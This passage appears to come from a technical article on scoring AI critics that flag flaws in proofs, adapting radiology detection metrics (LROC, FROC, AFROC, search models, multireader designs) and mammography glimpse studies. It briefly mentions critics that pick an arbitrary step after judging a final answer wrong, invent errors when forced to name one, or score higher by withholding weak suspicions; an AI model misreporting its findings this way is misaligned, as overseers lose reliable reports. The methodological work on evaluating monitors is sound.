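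B locates half the flaws, but one of them is in F4, the flawed proof it rates lowest. If it had located the flaws in F1 and F2 instead, its area would be 8/16, or 0.50. A correct location adds more to the area when the rating is high, because the overseer would still flag that item at a strict threshold.

The points on the two curves show what someone would get from each critic at a given threshold:

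| Proofs flagged | Clean proofs flagged | Flawed proofs flagged | Flagged and located by A | Flagged and located by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 70 or more | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rated 50 or more | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rated 30 or more | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| All | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

At a threshold of 50, both critics flag the same four proofs. A mathematician who checks only the named steps will find three flaws with A's help and one with B's.

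The same calculation can allow partial credit. Clarkson (2007), in *Estimation receiver operating characteristic curve and ideal observers for combined detection/estimation tasks*, scores how useful the answer is instead of marking the location right or wrong. A pair of one clean and one flawed item scores zero if the clean item has the higher rating. Otherwise, it gets the score of the answer on the flawed item. The area under the curve is the average score over all pairs.

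This lets a tester include the reason in the score. Suppose the right step with the wrong reason is worth half a point, and A's reason is wrong on F2. A's total drops from 11 to 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and its area from 0.69 to 0.56. Clarkson advises setting the scores by how much a good answer is worth, so half a point would be too generous if the writer can't repair the step without the right reason.

### How far apart the two areas should be

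Some gap between the ROC and LROC areas is normal, because even a good critic sometimes finds a sound step more suspicious than the flawed one. Swensson (1996), in *Unified measurement of observer performance in detecting and localizing target objects*, offers a model that predicts the size of the gap. He illustrated it with radiologists searching chest X-rays for nodules. Applied to a critic and a proof, its three assumptions are:

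1. The rating and the named step both depend on the most suspicious thing the critic finds in the proof.
2. The critic names the right step only when the flaw is that most suspicious thing.
3. The flaw does not change how suspicious the sound steps look.

If we draw one flawed proof and one clean proof, we can compare three levels of suspicion: the level at the flaw, the highest level elsewhere in the flawed proof, and the highest level in the clean proof. Unless there is a tie, one of the three is the greatest.

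If the flawed step has the highest score of all the steps in the two proofs, the critic rates the flawed proof higher and names the right step. The chance of this is the LROC area, *L*. If another step in the flawed proof has the highest score, the critic still rates that proof higher but names the wrong step. If a step in the clean proof has the highest score, the critic rates the clean proof higher.

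The last two cases both involve false suspicion of a sound step. By the third assumption, a sound step looks no worse in a flawed proof than in a clean one, so when the flaw's suspicion is not the greatest, the other two are equally likely to be. Each therefore has a chance of (1 − *L*)/2. The ROC area covers the first two cases, in which the flawed proof has the higher rating:

ROC area = *L* + (1 − *L*)/2 = (1 + *L*)/2

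Turned round, the LROC area should be twice the ROC area minus 1. For A and B, that is 2 × 0.8125 − 1, or 0.625. In terms of the 16 pairs:

| Result of the pair | Predicted | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proof rated higher, right step named | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Flawed proof rated higher, wrong step named | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Clean proof rated higher | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The model is easy to check because it predicts that the last two rows will be equal. They are close to equal for A, but B has more than twice as many pairs in the middle row as in the bottom row.

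But eight proofs are far too few to test the prediction, because changing one answer is enough to reverse the conclusion about either critic. If A had named the wrong step in F3, its area would have been 8/16, or 0.50, which is below the prediction instead of above it. If B had named the right step in F1, its area would have been exactly 0.625.

Short items need a small correction. A clean twelve-step proof has twelve sound steps that might look suspicious, and a flawed one has eleven. If all 23 sound steps are equally likely to raise a false suspicion, the most suspicious one will be in the clean proof slightly more than half the time (12/23). This raises the predicted LROC area from 0.625 to 0.64, or to 0.69 for three-step proofs.

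### Where the model holds

Swensson and Judy (1981), in *Detection of noisy visual targets*, tested an earlier version of the model in a controlled experiment. They made 80 grainy images resembling CT scans, half of them with a dark spot at one of eight positions around a ring. They first told six observers where the spot would be if there was one, and measured how well the observers detected it. From this they predicted how well the same people would detect and locate the spot when it could be at any of the eight positions. Some observers also did the task with two and four positions. The predictions were accurate for both detection and location.

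These images suit the model because adding a spot at one position doesn't change the noise at the other seven. But in a proof, if step 7 wrongly concludes that x = y, step 8 may use that result and look wrong too. A critic might then name step 8, in which case the flaw in step 7 would have raised the rating, but the critic would get no credit for the location.

The first assumption can also fail. A program can satisfy it by design, like the one in *Benchmarking deep learning-based reconstruction methods for photoacoustic computed tomography*, which scores four possible lesion sites and uses the highest score for the whole image. But a language model writes its rating and its chosen step separately, so the rating may not reflect its doubt about that step. It might rate a proof 80 because of many small doubts and then report only one of them. A tester can check for this by asking the model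 to rate the named step as well as the whole proof.

Swensson's model fits real detection programs only in part. *Operating characteristics predicted by models for diagnostic tasks involving lesion localization* (2008) compared it with two other models on four sets of marks that programs had made on mammograms. On three of the sets, all the models fitted well where confidence was high. Where confidence was low, Swensson's tended to fit worse, especially for free-response curves. The main cause was that the programs never mark some places, so lowering the threshold adds only a limited number of marks. The clean proof in which A and B found nothing is similar.

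Wunderlich and Noo call Swensson's assumptions relatively strong, and they estimate the LROC area by counting pairs, as in the example. A tester can also count pairs and use Swensson's model only as a benchmark for the gap.

### Knowing that something is wrong, but not where

Now suppose B reviews 400 flawed and 400 clean proofs, and its areas are still 0.81 and 0.38. The gap between 0.38 and the predicted 0.625 is at least six times its standard error, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The flaws must be raising B's ratings even when B names another step, which means B can detect that a proof is flawed without locating the flaw.

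This could happen in several ways. Planting the flaws may have left a trace that the critic could detect. The critic may have detected a wrong final answer and then picked a step to report as the flaw, much as the physics monitors did. It may also have detected a flaw's effects on later steps.

A strict acceptance rule can also produce a shortfall, so the tester should check how much of it remains under a looser rule. Without clean twins, the flawed proofs may come from harder problems, which could make all their steps look more suspicious.

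Swensson's relation also requires the suspicion of the flaw to be independent of the suspicion elsewhere in the same proof. If a hard proof makes every step look doubtful, the two rise and fall together, which pushes the LROC area above the prediction. This increase can hide a shortfall, so an LROC area that matches the prediction is weaker evidence when the proofs vary a lot in difficulty.

### Half-second glimpses of mammograms

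Radiologists sometimes report that an image looks bad before they have found anything specific in it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 49 breast imaging specialists (*A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, 2016). In the first, 14 of the specialists saw each pair of mammograms, one of each breast, for half a second. They then clicked the most likely location of an abnormality on a blank outline and rated how abnormal the case looked.

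When both images came from the same woman, the radiologists separated abnormal from normal cases with a d′ of 1.14. d′ is the distance between the two groups' average ratings, measured in standard deviations, and guessing gives 0. Only 21% of their clicks on abnormal cases fell in the right region, compared with 18% expected from random clicks. They were no more accurate when they were more confident.

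Swensson's model predicts much better localization than this. If the ratings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1.14 corresponds to an ROC area of about 0.79, for which the model predicts an LROC area of about 0.58. The actual LROC area was at most 0.21, because it can't exceed the share of correct locations.

In the second experiment, 15 radiologists saw one breast at a time. Each image showed a breast with a subtle abnormality, a healthy woman's breast, or the apparently normal breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. The radiologists distinguished the opposite breasts from healthy women's with a d′ of 0.59, or an ROC area of about 0.66, compared with a d′ of 1.16 for breasts with a visible abnormality. The opposite breasts had no lesion, so the radiologists can't have achieved this result by spotting one and clicking slightly off target.

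Evans and colleagues then showed 11 radiologists small patches, each about an eighth of a breast. Even when a patch contained no lesion, the radiologists could detect that it came from a woman with cancer with a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40, whether it showed the breast with the lesion or the other one. Eight of these signals, if independent, would combine to a d′ of about 1, similar to the result for a whole breast. This contradicts two of Swensson's assumptions, because tissue away from the lesion does look different, and a reader may be combining many faint signs instead of relying on the most suspicious one.

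Dense breasts have a higher risk of cancer, but density doesn't seem to explain the result. Other radiologists' density ratings of the single breasts had almost no correlation with the abnormality ratings (0.06). The experiment doesn't completely rule out this explanation, because density could have produced an effect as large as the one for the opposite breast.

The signal may even appear before the cancer does. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues showed 23 radiologists mammograms of women who later developed cancer. Even the mammograms with no visible sign of cancer looked more abnormal to the radiologists than those of women who stayed healthy.

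A longer look doesn't seem to improve a radiologist's first impression of a mammogram. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, let 11 radiologists view mammograms for as long as they liked but told them to report a first impression without searching. These radiologists did about as well as 16 others who had half a second.

### Objections to the glimpse studies

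Carrigan and colleagues doubt that radiologists detect a distinct mass without learning anything about where it is. On low-density breasts, where masses are easier to see, about 35% of their readers' clicks after a correct detection landed inside the mass when the image appeared for a quarter of a second, and 55% when it appeared for a full second. The rate expected by chance was 4.4%. On dense breasts, readers gave the right verdict with the wrong location no more often than they would have by lucky guessing.

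Besides the near misses, some wrong clicks landed on normal tissue that resembled a mass. Carrigan and colleagues also point out that a reader who fails to beat chance may still have location information that the test is too weak to detect. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* adds indirect evidence from chest X-rays. When radiologists saw an image for a fifth of a second, the position of a nodule shifted their attention even though it was irrelevant to their task.

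The type of abnormality probably explains much of the disagreement. Carrigan and colleagues used single masses, while Evans and colleagues included architectural distortions, which disturb the pattern of the tissue without forming a distinct lump. Most of the objections don't apply to the opposite-breast result, but it shows that readers can detect disease when there is nothing to locate. It is much less certain that they can detect a distinct mass without any idea where it is.

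The impression is also unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images twice, seeing each for half a second. Only 13 met the minimum standard for reliability (a correlation of 0.6 between their own ratings), and different radiologists agreed poorly with one another (0.31).

People can learn such a signal from verdicts alone. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) trained 15 people with no medical background over nine sessions, telling them after each image only whether it was normal or abnormal. Nine improved steadily and learned to detect abnormality even in images with no visible lesion, though they retained little of this a week later. A neural network built to detect breast cancer struggled with the same images.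 An AI critic trained only on verdicts has the same opportunity to learn such a signal, though the study doesn't show that AI critics do.

### One flaw and one compulsory answer

The LROC format is simple and easy to score, and an overseer can't raise its score by listing many objections, as it could in *FLAWS*. But the format requires each flawed item to contain only one flaw. In the proof about the circle, a critic that noticed the errors in steps 5 and 9 could report only one of them. Items with several flaws need a format that allows several marks.

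The overseer must also name a location in clean work, just as Evans and colleagues asked their radiologists to click somewhere even when they thought an image was normal. These locations don't affect the LROC area, so two overseers can get the same score even if one picks a delicate step in each clean proof and the other picks an obviously sound one. Anyone who later has to check their objections will notice the difference.

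Requiring a language model to name a location could also change its rating. A critic that has to name a step in a sound proof may invent an error there and then rate the proof as more suspicious. The tester can reduce this risk by asking which step the critic would check first and stating that a rating of 0 is acceptable. The tester can also have the critic rate some of the proofs again without naming a step. If the ROC area for those proofs is clearly higher without the named step, the requirement is making the critic worse at telling flawed proofs from sound ones.

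## Scoring an overseer that may report any number of flaws

Most critics write a list of objections, and the free-response format keeps the whole list. The LROC test kept only critic A's strongest suspicion about each of the eight proofs. Suppose this is A's full list, with one real flaw in each flawed proof:

| Proof | Rating of the mark on the real flaw | Ratings of false marks |
|---|---|---|
| C1 (clean) | | None |
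| C2 (clean) | | 20 |
| C3 (clean) | | 40, 35 |
| C4 (clean) | | 60 |
| F1 | 90 | 45 |
| F2 | 70 | None |
| F3 | 50 | 30 |
| F4 | 15 | 30 |

A slightly suspected the real flaw in F4, but it suspected a sound step more, so the LROC test recorded only its suspicion of the sound step.

### The FROC curve

The free-response ROC (FROC) curve plots two numbers for every threshold *t*:

false marks per item = (false marks rated *t* or higher) / (all items)

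share of flaws hit = (flaws with a mark rated *t* or higher) / (all flaws)

The first goes on the horizontal axis and counts false marks in clean and flawed items alike. A's list gives these points, among others:

| Threshold | False marks per item | Share of flaws hit |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 2/4 |
| 50 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 40 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| 15 | 7/8 | 4/4 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 adds two false marks and finds no more flaws. Lowering it further to 15 finds the last flaw but adds four more false marks. A critic that doesn't rate its objections has no threshold to vary, so it gives only one combination of flaws found and false marks.

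A's curve stops at 7/8, and the tester can't extend it without knowing which false marks A considered but left out. If A had missed the flaw in F4, the tester could find the miss in the answer key and give that flaw the lowest possible rating. But if A suspected a sound step in F2 and decided not to mention it, the tester would have no record of that suspicion. With the threshold at the lowest rating, the share of flaws hit would be 1 by definition, but the number of false marks would be unknown.

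Counting the sound steps doesn't solve this. In *Empirical plots from FROC data*, a chapter of his online textbook, Chakraborty calls it naive to estimate the number of possible false marks by dividing the area of an image by the area of a lesion, since radiologists don't pay equal attention to every region. Eye tracking shows some of the places a radiologist considered but misses anything noticed in peripheral vision. A model's written reasoning may include some of the suspicions it dropped, but could also be incomplete.

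### The AFROC curve and its area

The alternative FROC (AFROC) curve keeps the share of flaws hit on the vertical axis and changes the horizontal one:

share of clean items marked = (clean items with at least one mark rated *t* or higher) / (clean items)

This share can't exceed 1, and a clean item with no marks is something the tester can observe. The curve can therefore continue in a straight line from its last point to the top right corner. The area under it is again a probability for a random pair, this time of one flaw and one clean item:

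AFROC area = P(flaw rated above every mark in the clean item) + ½ P(equal ratings)

An unmarked flaw and an unmarked clean item both get the lowest rating, so they tie.

A's marks on the flaws in F1 and F2 outrank all four clean proofs. The mark in F3 outranks three, and the faint one in F4 outranks only C1, which has no marks. That makes 12 of 16 pairs, or 0.75. The ROC area for the same critic was 0.81 and the LROC area 0.69, and the whole difference comes from F4:

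| Area | Pairs won by F4 | Reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC | 2 | Its highest mark, a false one rated 30, outranks C1 and C2 | 13/16 = 0.81 |
| AFROC | 1 | The mark on its flaw, rated 15, outranks C1 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| LROC | 0 | The one location A named is wrong | 11/16 = 0.69 |

When all three areas come from the same list and each flawed item has one flaw, they always fall in this order, though they can be equal. Under the ROC, A gets credit for a false alarm that happened to be in a flawed proof. A study of 3D breast ultrasound, *Validation of radiologists’ findings by computer-aided detection (CAD) software*, used the AFROC to avoid giving readers this kind of credit.

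### What 0.5 means

Guessing gives an ROC area of 0.5 but a much lower AFROC area. Suppose a critic marks one random step in each twelve-step proof and gives that mark a random rating. It hits the flaw 1 time in 12, and that hit outranks the mark in a clean proof half the time, so its AFROC area is 1/24, or about 0.04.

A critic that never reports anything scores exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Chakraborty defends this score with the example of an expert who finds none of the very faint lesions but never mistakes normal tissue for a lesion. The expert deserves some credit for leaving healthy patients alone. But a critic that returns an empty list because of a software fault gets the same credit, so reports should always give the share of flaws hit next to the area.

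The credit for silence can also reward a critic for holding back. If A reported only marks rated 50 or higher, it would lose its hit in F4, but C2 and C3 would no longer have any marks. F4 would then tie with three clean proofs and earn 1.5 points, instead of the 1 point it earned with the faint mark. A's area would rise from 0.75 to 12.5/16, or 0.78, even though it found one fewer flaw.

Reporting only strong suspicions can also lower an overseer's area. In *FROC vs. wAFROC*, another chapter of the textbook, a simulated expert reader has a weighted area (explained below) of 0.71 when it reports only strong suspicions and 0.87 when it reports all its suspicions. Testers should therefore ask every overseer to use the same low threshold for reporting suspicions.

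### Adding a second flaw

Suppose the proof in F1 has a second flaw, which A never marks. There are now five flaws and 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. The new flaw ties with C1 and loses to the other clean proofs, so A has 12.5 points out of 20 and its AFROC area falls to 0.63.

F1 now counts for two-fifths of the score, while each of the other flawed proofs counts for one-fifth. The weighted AFROC curve gives every flawed item the same influence. Each flaw gets a weight, the weights within an item add up to 1, and the vertical axis becomes

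weighted share of flaws hit = (total weight of flaws with a mark rated *t* or higher) / (flawed items)

The weights can also reflect how serious each flaw is:

| Weight of the flaw A found in F1 | Weight of the flaw A missed | Weighted AFROC area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

If A found the fatal gap and missed a slip in notation, its area is close to the original 0.75. If it found the slip and missed the fatal gap, its area is barely above that of a silent critic. In radiology, the weights can come from the death rate for each type of lesion. For proofs or code, they would have to come from the severity labels in the answer key, and the tester should set the weights before seeing any results.

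With equal weights, the weighted and unweighted areas are almost the same here (0.64 and 0.63), but they can differ widely when some items have many flaws. If F1 had ten flaws and A had rated all of them 90, the unweighted area would be 48/52, or 0.92, but the weighted area would be 0.75. Chakraborty realized how serious this problem could be when a researcher asked him about bone scans, where one patient may have a few lesions and another a hundred.

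### Why the area under the FROC curve misleads

Unlike the other curves, the FROC curve has no fixed width, and its area grows as a reader makes more false marks. A's FROC area is 0.625. If A added ten more false marks, all rated 10, its FROC area would rise to 1.875. Its AFROC area would stay at 0.75, because A rated every flaw higher than 10.

Chakraborty's *The FROC should not be used to measure performance* illustrates the objection with two extreme cases. A perfect reader finds every lesion and makes no false marks, so the FROC curve is a vertical line with no area under it. A worthless reader makes only false marks, so the curve lies flat along the horizontal axis and also has no area under it. The area under the AFROC curve is 1 for the perfect reader and 0 for the worthless one.

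Real readers show the problem as well. *Empirical plots from FROC data* gives the areas for four readers under five imaging conditions. This table shows one of the conditions:

| Reader | FROC area | ROC area | AFROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Reader 4 has by far the largest FROC area and the smallest ROC area, while reader 5 has the smallest FROC area and the best score on both other measures. Across all 20 combinations of reader and condition, the FROC area tends to fall as the ROC area rises, though only very weakly (*R*² = 0.03). The AFROC area rises with the ROC area (*R*² = 0.73). A measure of skill is hard to defend if it falls when readers get better at telling healthy patients from sick ones, although it is a little odd for Chakraborty to use the ROC area as the gold standard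 here, since he faults it for ignoring location.

### Sensitivity at fixed false-mark rates

People who build detection programs usually report the share of lesions found at a chosen number of false marks per image, and rarely use the whole FROC area. CAMELYON16, a contest for programs that look for breast cancer in slides of lymph nodes, averages this share at ¼, ½, 1, 2, 4 and 8 false marks per slide. The contest counts false marks only on slides without cancer (Bándi, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2022, *Domain adaptation strategies for cancer-independent detection of lymph node metastases*).

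Their own results suggest that such a score can reveal a decline that scoring the verdict alone would miss. They trained a network on breast cancer and then retrained it on colon cancer, using a method meant to preserve what it had learned. On the breast slides, its ROC area hardly changed (0.969 before and 0.975 after), but its CAMELYON16 score fell from 0.84 to 0.77. The network still separated slides with cancer from those without, but it seems to have become worse at finding each tumour. The 95% intervals for the two CAMELYON16 scores overlap, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

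Critic A shows the weakness of fixed rates. Even at its lowest threshold, it makes only four false marks in four clean proofs, or one per proof, so it has no results at rates of 2, 4 or 8. It hits ¾ of the flaws at rates of ¼ and ½, and all of them at a rate of 1. A scorer could carry the last value forward and give A an average of 0.92, but half of the rates in that average would be ones A never reached.

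This matters most for good readers, who make few false marks. *FROC vs. wAFROC* simulates two readers on 500 clean and 700 flawed cases. The second is better at telling lesions from harmless tissue but reports only strong suspicions. The first reports nearly everything:

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| False marks per case at the end of the curve | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Share of lesions hit at the end of the curve | 0.59 | 0.40 |
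| ROC area | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| Weighted AFROC area | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| ROC area if both report every suspicion | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Weighted AFROC area if both report every suspicion | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The two FROC curves overlap only between 0 and 0.05 false marks per case, so comparing the readers at any higher rate would require extrapolating the better reader's curve. The ROC area ranks the worse reader slightly higher. The weighted AFROC area ranks them correctly, though it understates the gap until both readers report everything. The first reader's weighted area is 0.57, only slightly above the 0.5 that a reader who marks nothing would score, even though the first reader finds 59% of the lesions.

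Chakraborty's one exception to his rule against the FROC is that two curves can be compared safely if they cover the same range of false marks. This can happen with two versions of a detection program but rarely happens with radiologists. The exception may apply more often to AI overseers, because a tester can tell each language model to list even the flaws it considers unlikely, and then compare the models at a rate of false marks that they all reach.

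Matching false-alarm rates also makes a comparison fairer. Doerrich, Schwab and colleagues (2026) tested programs that look for polyps in colonoscopy videos in *TRUE-Colon*. With the same confidence threshold for every program, RT-DETR found the polyp in 72% of the frames that had one and YOLOv8 in 51%. But RT-DETR also raised false alarms in 8% of clean frames, against 2% for YOLOv8. When the researchers set each program's threshold so that false alarms occurred in 4% to 5% of clean frames, RT-DETR's lead shrank from 21 points to 5 (65% against 60%).

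### The case for other measures

In 2009, Bandos and colleagues proposed an index to repair the FROC area. It starts from the area, subtracts a penalty for false marks, adds credit for the flaws found and allows for the size of the target. The result measures how much better a reader does than guessing would. This answers the objection that a perfect reader gets the same FROC area as a worthless one.

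In 2008, Gur and Rockette questioned the free-response method and argued that the plain ROC is more clinically relevant, even in breast cancer screening. Their position makes most sense if the decision is whether to call a patient back for more tests. In his reply, *Counterpoint to Performance Assessment of Diagnostic Systems Under the FROC Paradigm*, Chakraborty agrees that the acceptance radius is ambiguous, that lesions of different importance need a suitable score, and that it is unclear how to handle several views of the same patient. He regards these as problems for further research and still rejects the ROC for tasks where location matters.

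In a 2017 debate with Chakraborty, Hillis argued that the choice between ROC and FROC depends on the research question. This is the most useful position for testing an AI overseer, because ROC is enough for an overseer that only passes or blocks outputs, but not for one whose objections someone will act on. Chakraborty's case against the raw FROC area is convincing for either use, but his case against comparing overseers at a fixed false-mark rate is weaker, provided they all reach that rate.

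### Finding candidates and judging them

A critic can miss a flaw because it never examined step 7 closely, or because it did and judged the division correct. Chakraborty's radiological search model separates these two failures. In the model, a reader first finds candidate flaws, some real and some false, then rates each one and reports those rated above a threshold.

The model assumes that the number of false candidates in an item varies at random around a fixed average (a Poisson distribution), so some items have none. Real readers run out of places that look even slightly suspicious, but Chakraborty's first model, from 1989, predicted that a reader who kept lowering the threshold would add false marks without limit. The later model also assumes that the ratings of false candidates and real flaws follow bell curves of equal width, with the curve for real flaws centred higher.

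*Search and classification performances* defines a measure for each skill:

search = P(finds the flaw in a flawed item) × P(finds no false candidate in a clean item)

classification = P(a real flaw that the reader has found gets a higher rating than a false candidate)

The search score runs from 0 to 1. For a reader who reports every suspicion, it equals the height of the ROC curve's last point minus that point's horizontal position. A reader who reports nothing scores 0, because avoiding false candidates earns no credit unless the reader also finds flaws. The classification score runs from 0.5, for guessing, to 1.

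If A's list contains everything it suspected, A found the flaw in all four flawed proofs but had false suspicions in three of the four clean ones, so its search score is 1 × ¼, or 0.25. For classification, each of the 4 hits is paired with each of the 7 false marks. The hit has the higher rating in 20 of the 28 pairs, which gives 0.71. Eight proofs are too few to judge a real critic, but the pattern would suggest that A's main weakness is suspecting sound steps.

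Chakraborty gives programs that search mammograms as a classic example of the same weakness. They mark something as suspicious in almost every image, so their search is poor, but they may be quite good at judging a given spot. Poor search and poor classification call for different training. A reader who searches poorly needs many clean cases to learn what normal variation looks like, while one who classifies poorly needs practice deciding whether a lesion at a marked spot is real. The proposer and validator in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* similarly divide the work into search and classification.

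A tester can measure classification separately by pointing a critic to a step and asking whether it is wrong. If the tester picks the sound steps at random, they will usually look less suspicious than the steps the critic picks itself, so the test will be too easy. Using sound steps that the critic wrongly marked in an earlier run makes the test more realistic.

Radiologists don't report every suspicion, so the end of the curve is hard to observe and researchers have to estimate it by fitting the model. Robert Wagner, who reviewed the model for a journal, suggested pressing radiologists for more ratings after they had reported all they wanted to. Extra points along the straight line to the corner would mean the radiologists were guessing, and points above the line would mean they had known more than they reported. Chakraborty thought this would take too much data and that forcing radiologists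 to guess was a bad idea. Both objections are weaker for a language model, because a tester can easily ask it again.

The model also leaves out "satisfaction of search", an effect in which disease in one part of an image makes readers more reluctant to mark other parts. For much the same reason, the model would not fit a critic that stops looking after finding one serious error.

### Using location to detect smaller differences

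Scoring locations may let a tester detect a difference between two overseers with fewer items. According to *The FROC should not be used to measure performance*, the search model predicts that a difference between readers in ROC area becomes about 1.4 to 2 times as large in AFROC area, depending on which of the model's three parameters differ. In *FROC vs. wAFROC*, two simulated readers with almost equal skill and the same reporting threshold differ by 0.037 in ROC area and 0.061 in weighted AFROC area.

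Part of this increase comes from the scale. *Meanings of FROC figures of merit* points out that useful ROC areas run from 0.5 to 1 and AFROC areas from 0 to 1, and compares the effect to measuring a temperature difference in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. The difference is a larger number in Fahrenheit, but the thermometer's errors are larger too, so a small difference is no easier to detect. How easily a difference can be detected depends on its size relative to its random variation.

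Chakraborty (2002), in *Comparison of free-response and ROC analyses in modality comparison studies*, compared the AFROC with the ROC on 200 simulated studies, each with five readers and 200 cases, half of which had one lesion. In half of the studies, the two imaging methods were equally good, and in the other half one was better. The AFROC separated the two groups of studies 1.6 times as well as the ROC. This factor was the same whether or not the ratings within an image were related to each other, even though the possibility of related ratings had been a common objection to the AFROC. Chakraborty believes most of the gain comes from removing the credit that the ROC gives for wrong locations.

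If the items were the only source of random variation, increasing the separation by a factor of 1.6 would be equivalent to using about 2.5 times as many items, because the number of items needed to reach a given separation grows with its square. Real studies also vary between readers, so the gain is likely to be smaller. The result also depends on the assumptions behind the simulation, a weakness Chakraborty concedes in his reply to Gur and Rockette. The chest X-ray results from Swensson, Maitz and colleagues support the same conclusion, but those radiologists gave one location per image instead of listing as many as they wanted.

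A later paper in this debate, *Performance assessments of diagnostic systems under the FROC paradigm*, argues that greater statistical power is a reason to choose a method only if the method measures what the evaluator wants to know. When an overseer is used as a gate, a difference in AFROC could be easy to detect yet have no effect on which items get through.

### Which curve to use for a long list of objections

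For critics that list several issues, the weighted AFROC area is the best single number for comparing them, provided the test has enough clean items. It gives credit for each flaw found, accounts for severity and prevents one item with many flaws from dominating the result. It also works well with an incomplete answer key because it ignores unmatched marks in flawed items, whereas the FROC counts a real flaw missing from the key as a false mark.

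However, the AFROC area depends only on the highest-rated false mark in each clean item, so it can leave out many false objections. Suppose A made fifty more false objections to C4, all rated 55. The area would still be 0.75, because C4 already has a false mark rated 60. But someone who read every objection rated 50 or higher would have to check 54 objections instead of four to find the same three flaws. At that threshold, the number of false marks per item on the FROC curve would rise from 0.125 to 6.4. A tester should report this number with the area whenever someone has to read the list of objections.

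The area is unreliable when there are few clean items. One of the image sets in *TRUE-Colon* has 332 test images with a polyp and only one without, so Doerrich and colleagues could not use it to measure false alarms. The AFROC1 curve is a variant for such sets. Its horizontal axis is the share of all items, clean or flawed, with at least one false mark. *Extracolonic findings*, a study of low-dose CT scans of the colon, used this approach to score detection because very few of its cases were normal.

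For A, the AFROC1 area is 25/32, or 0.78. Chakraborty recommends the weighted version of AFROC1 when clean items are scarce, but otherwise prefers the ordinary weighted AFROC for two reasons. A false mark does less harm in a patient with cancer than in a healthy one, since the follow-up tests may find the cancer anyway. Readers may also mark sick and healthy patients differently, and the AFROC1 area then depends on the mix of the two in the test. The first reason is weaker for a critic whose objections go straight to a program that rewrites the work, because a false objection can then damage a sound section of a flawed proof.

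AI researchers more often report precision and recall. For marks, recall is the share of flaws hit, which is the vertical axis of the FROC curve. Precision is the share of marks that are hits. At a threshold of 50, A has three hits and one false mark, so its precision is 75%. At 40 it is 50%, and at 15 it is 4/11, or 36%. Precision follows from the FROC curve and the number of flaws per item. If *h* is the share of flaws hit and *m* is the number of false marks per item, then

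precision = *h* / (*h* + *m* × items / flaws)

This makes precision depend heavily on how common flaws are. A's test has one flaw for every two proofs. At a threshold of 50, its precision on that test is 75%. If A kept the same *h* and *m* in real work with only one flaw for every ten proofs, its precision would be 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.125 × 10), or 38%.

Average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall, has the same problem. It also doesn't separate false marks in clean items from those in flawed ones, so Doerrich and colleagues report false alarms on clean frames separately.

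## Comparing overseers when items and readers both vary

In the early 1990s, ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms without knowing the diagnoses. Of the women, 27 had breast cancer and 123 still showed no sign of it three years later. *Variability in Radiologists' Interpretations of Mammograms* (Elmore, Wells and colleagues, 1994) reports that individual radiologists recommended an immediate work-up for between 74% and 96% of the women with cancer and between 11% and 65% of the women without it. A study using only one of these radiologists could have concluded that false alarms were fairly rare or that most healthy women would get one, depending on the radiologist.

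The radiologists also disagreed about location. Howard (1994), in *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management*, a thesis on the same study, compared which breast each radiologist named as having the most suspicious lesion. In 42% of the women, at least two radiologists named different breasts. That figure makes disagreement look more common than it was, because one dissenter among the ten readers is enough for a woman to count. Across all 45 pairs of readers, the rate of disagreement was 12%.

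Five months later, the ten radiologists read the same films again, and seven didn't realize they had seen them before. Each radiologist's diagnoses agreed better with their own earlier ones than with their colleagues'. But for 14% of the women, at least one radiologist recommended a biopsy of one breast the first time and of the other the second time.

Some of the variation comes from what readers notice and some from how cautious they are. When the radiologists met to discuss one disputed film, one admitted not seeing the asymmetry that worried a colleague, while another considered that much asymmetry tolerable. A larger test, in which 108 radiologists from 50 accredited US centres read the same 79 screening mammograms, suggests that caution accounts for much of the variation. Their sensitivities spanned at least 40 percentage points, and their rates of recommending a biopsy for women without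 cancer spanned at least 45. But their ROC areas, which don't depend on a single threshold, differed by no more than about 11%.

Records from everyday practice are harder to interpret. OBG Management (2008) summarizes data on 123 radiologists who read 35,895 diagnostic mammograms and whose sensitivities ranged from 27% to 100%. But each radiologist saw different patients, so a radiologist with low sensitivity may have been less skilled or may have had harder films.

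To avoid this problem, every reader can judge every item, using both methods if the aim is to compare two, such as two kinds of scan or two ways of prompting a critic. Statisticians call this a factorial or fully crossed design. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) compares it with a design in which each method has its own readers. With about 135 cases, the crossed design needs 8 readers and 2,144 readings, while the other needs 20 readers and 2,700 readings to have the same chance of detecting the same difference. There is rarely a reason to use another design for AI overseers, since a model doesn't get tired or remember the item from the previous session.

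### How the variation adds up

Suppose five models each check 100 flawed proofs. A check scores 1 if the model hits the flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and the average score is 0.70. With *N* items and *J* readers, the variance of that average is

item variance / *N* + reader variance / *J* + interaction variance / (*NJ*)

The item variance reflects how much the proofs differ in difficulty, and the reader variance how much the models differ in skill. The interaction variance covers everything else, such as a model's particular weakness on one proof, or plain chance in a single run. Here are some plausible values:

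| Source | Variance | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
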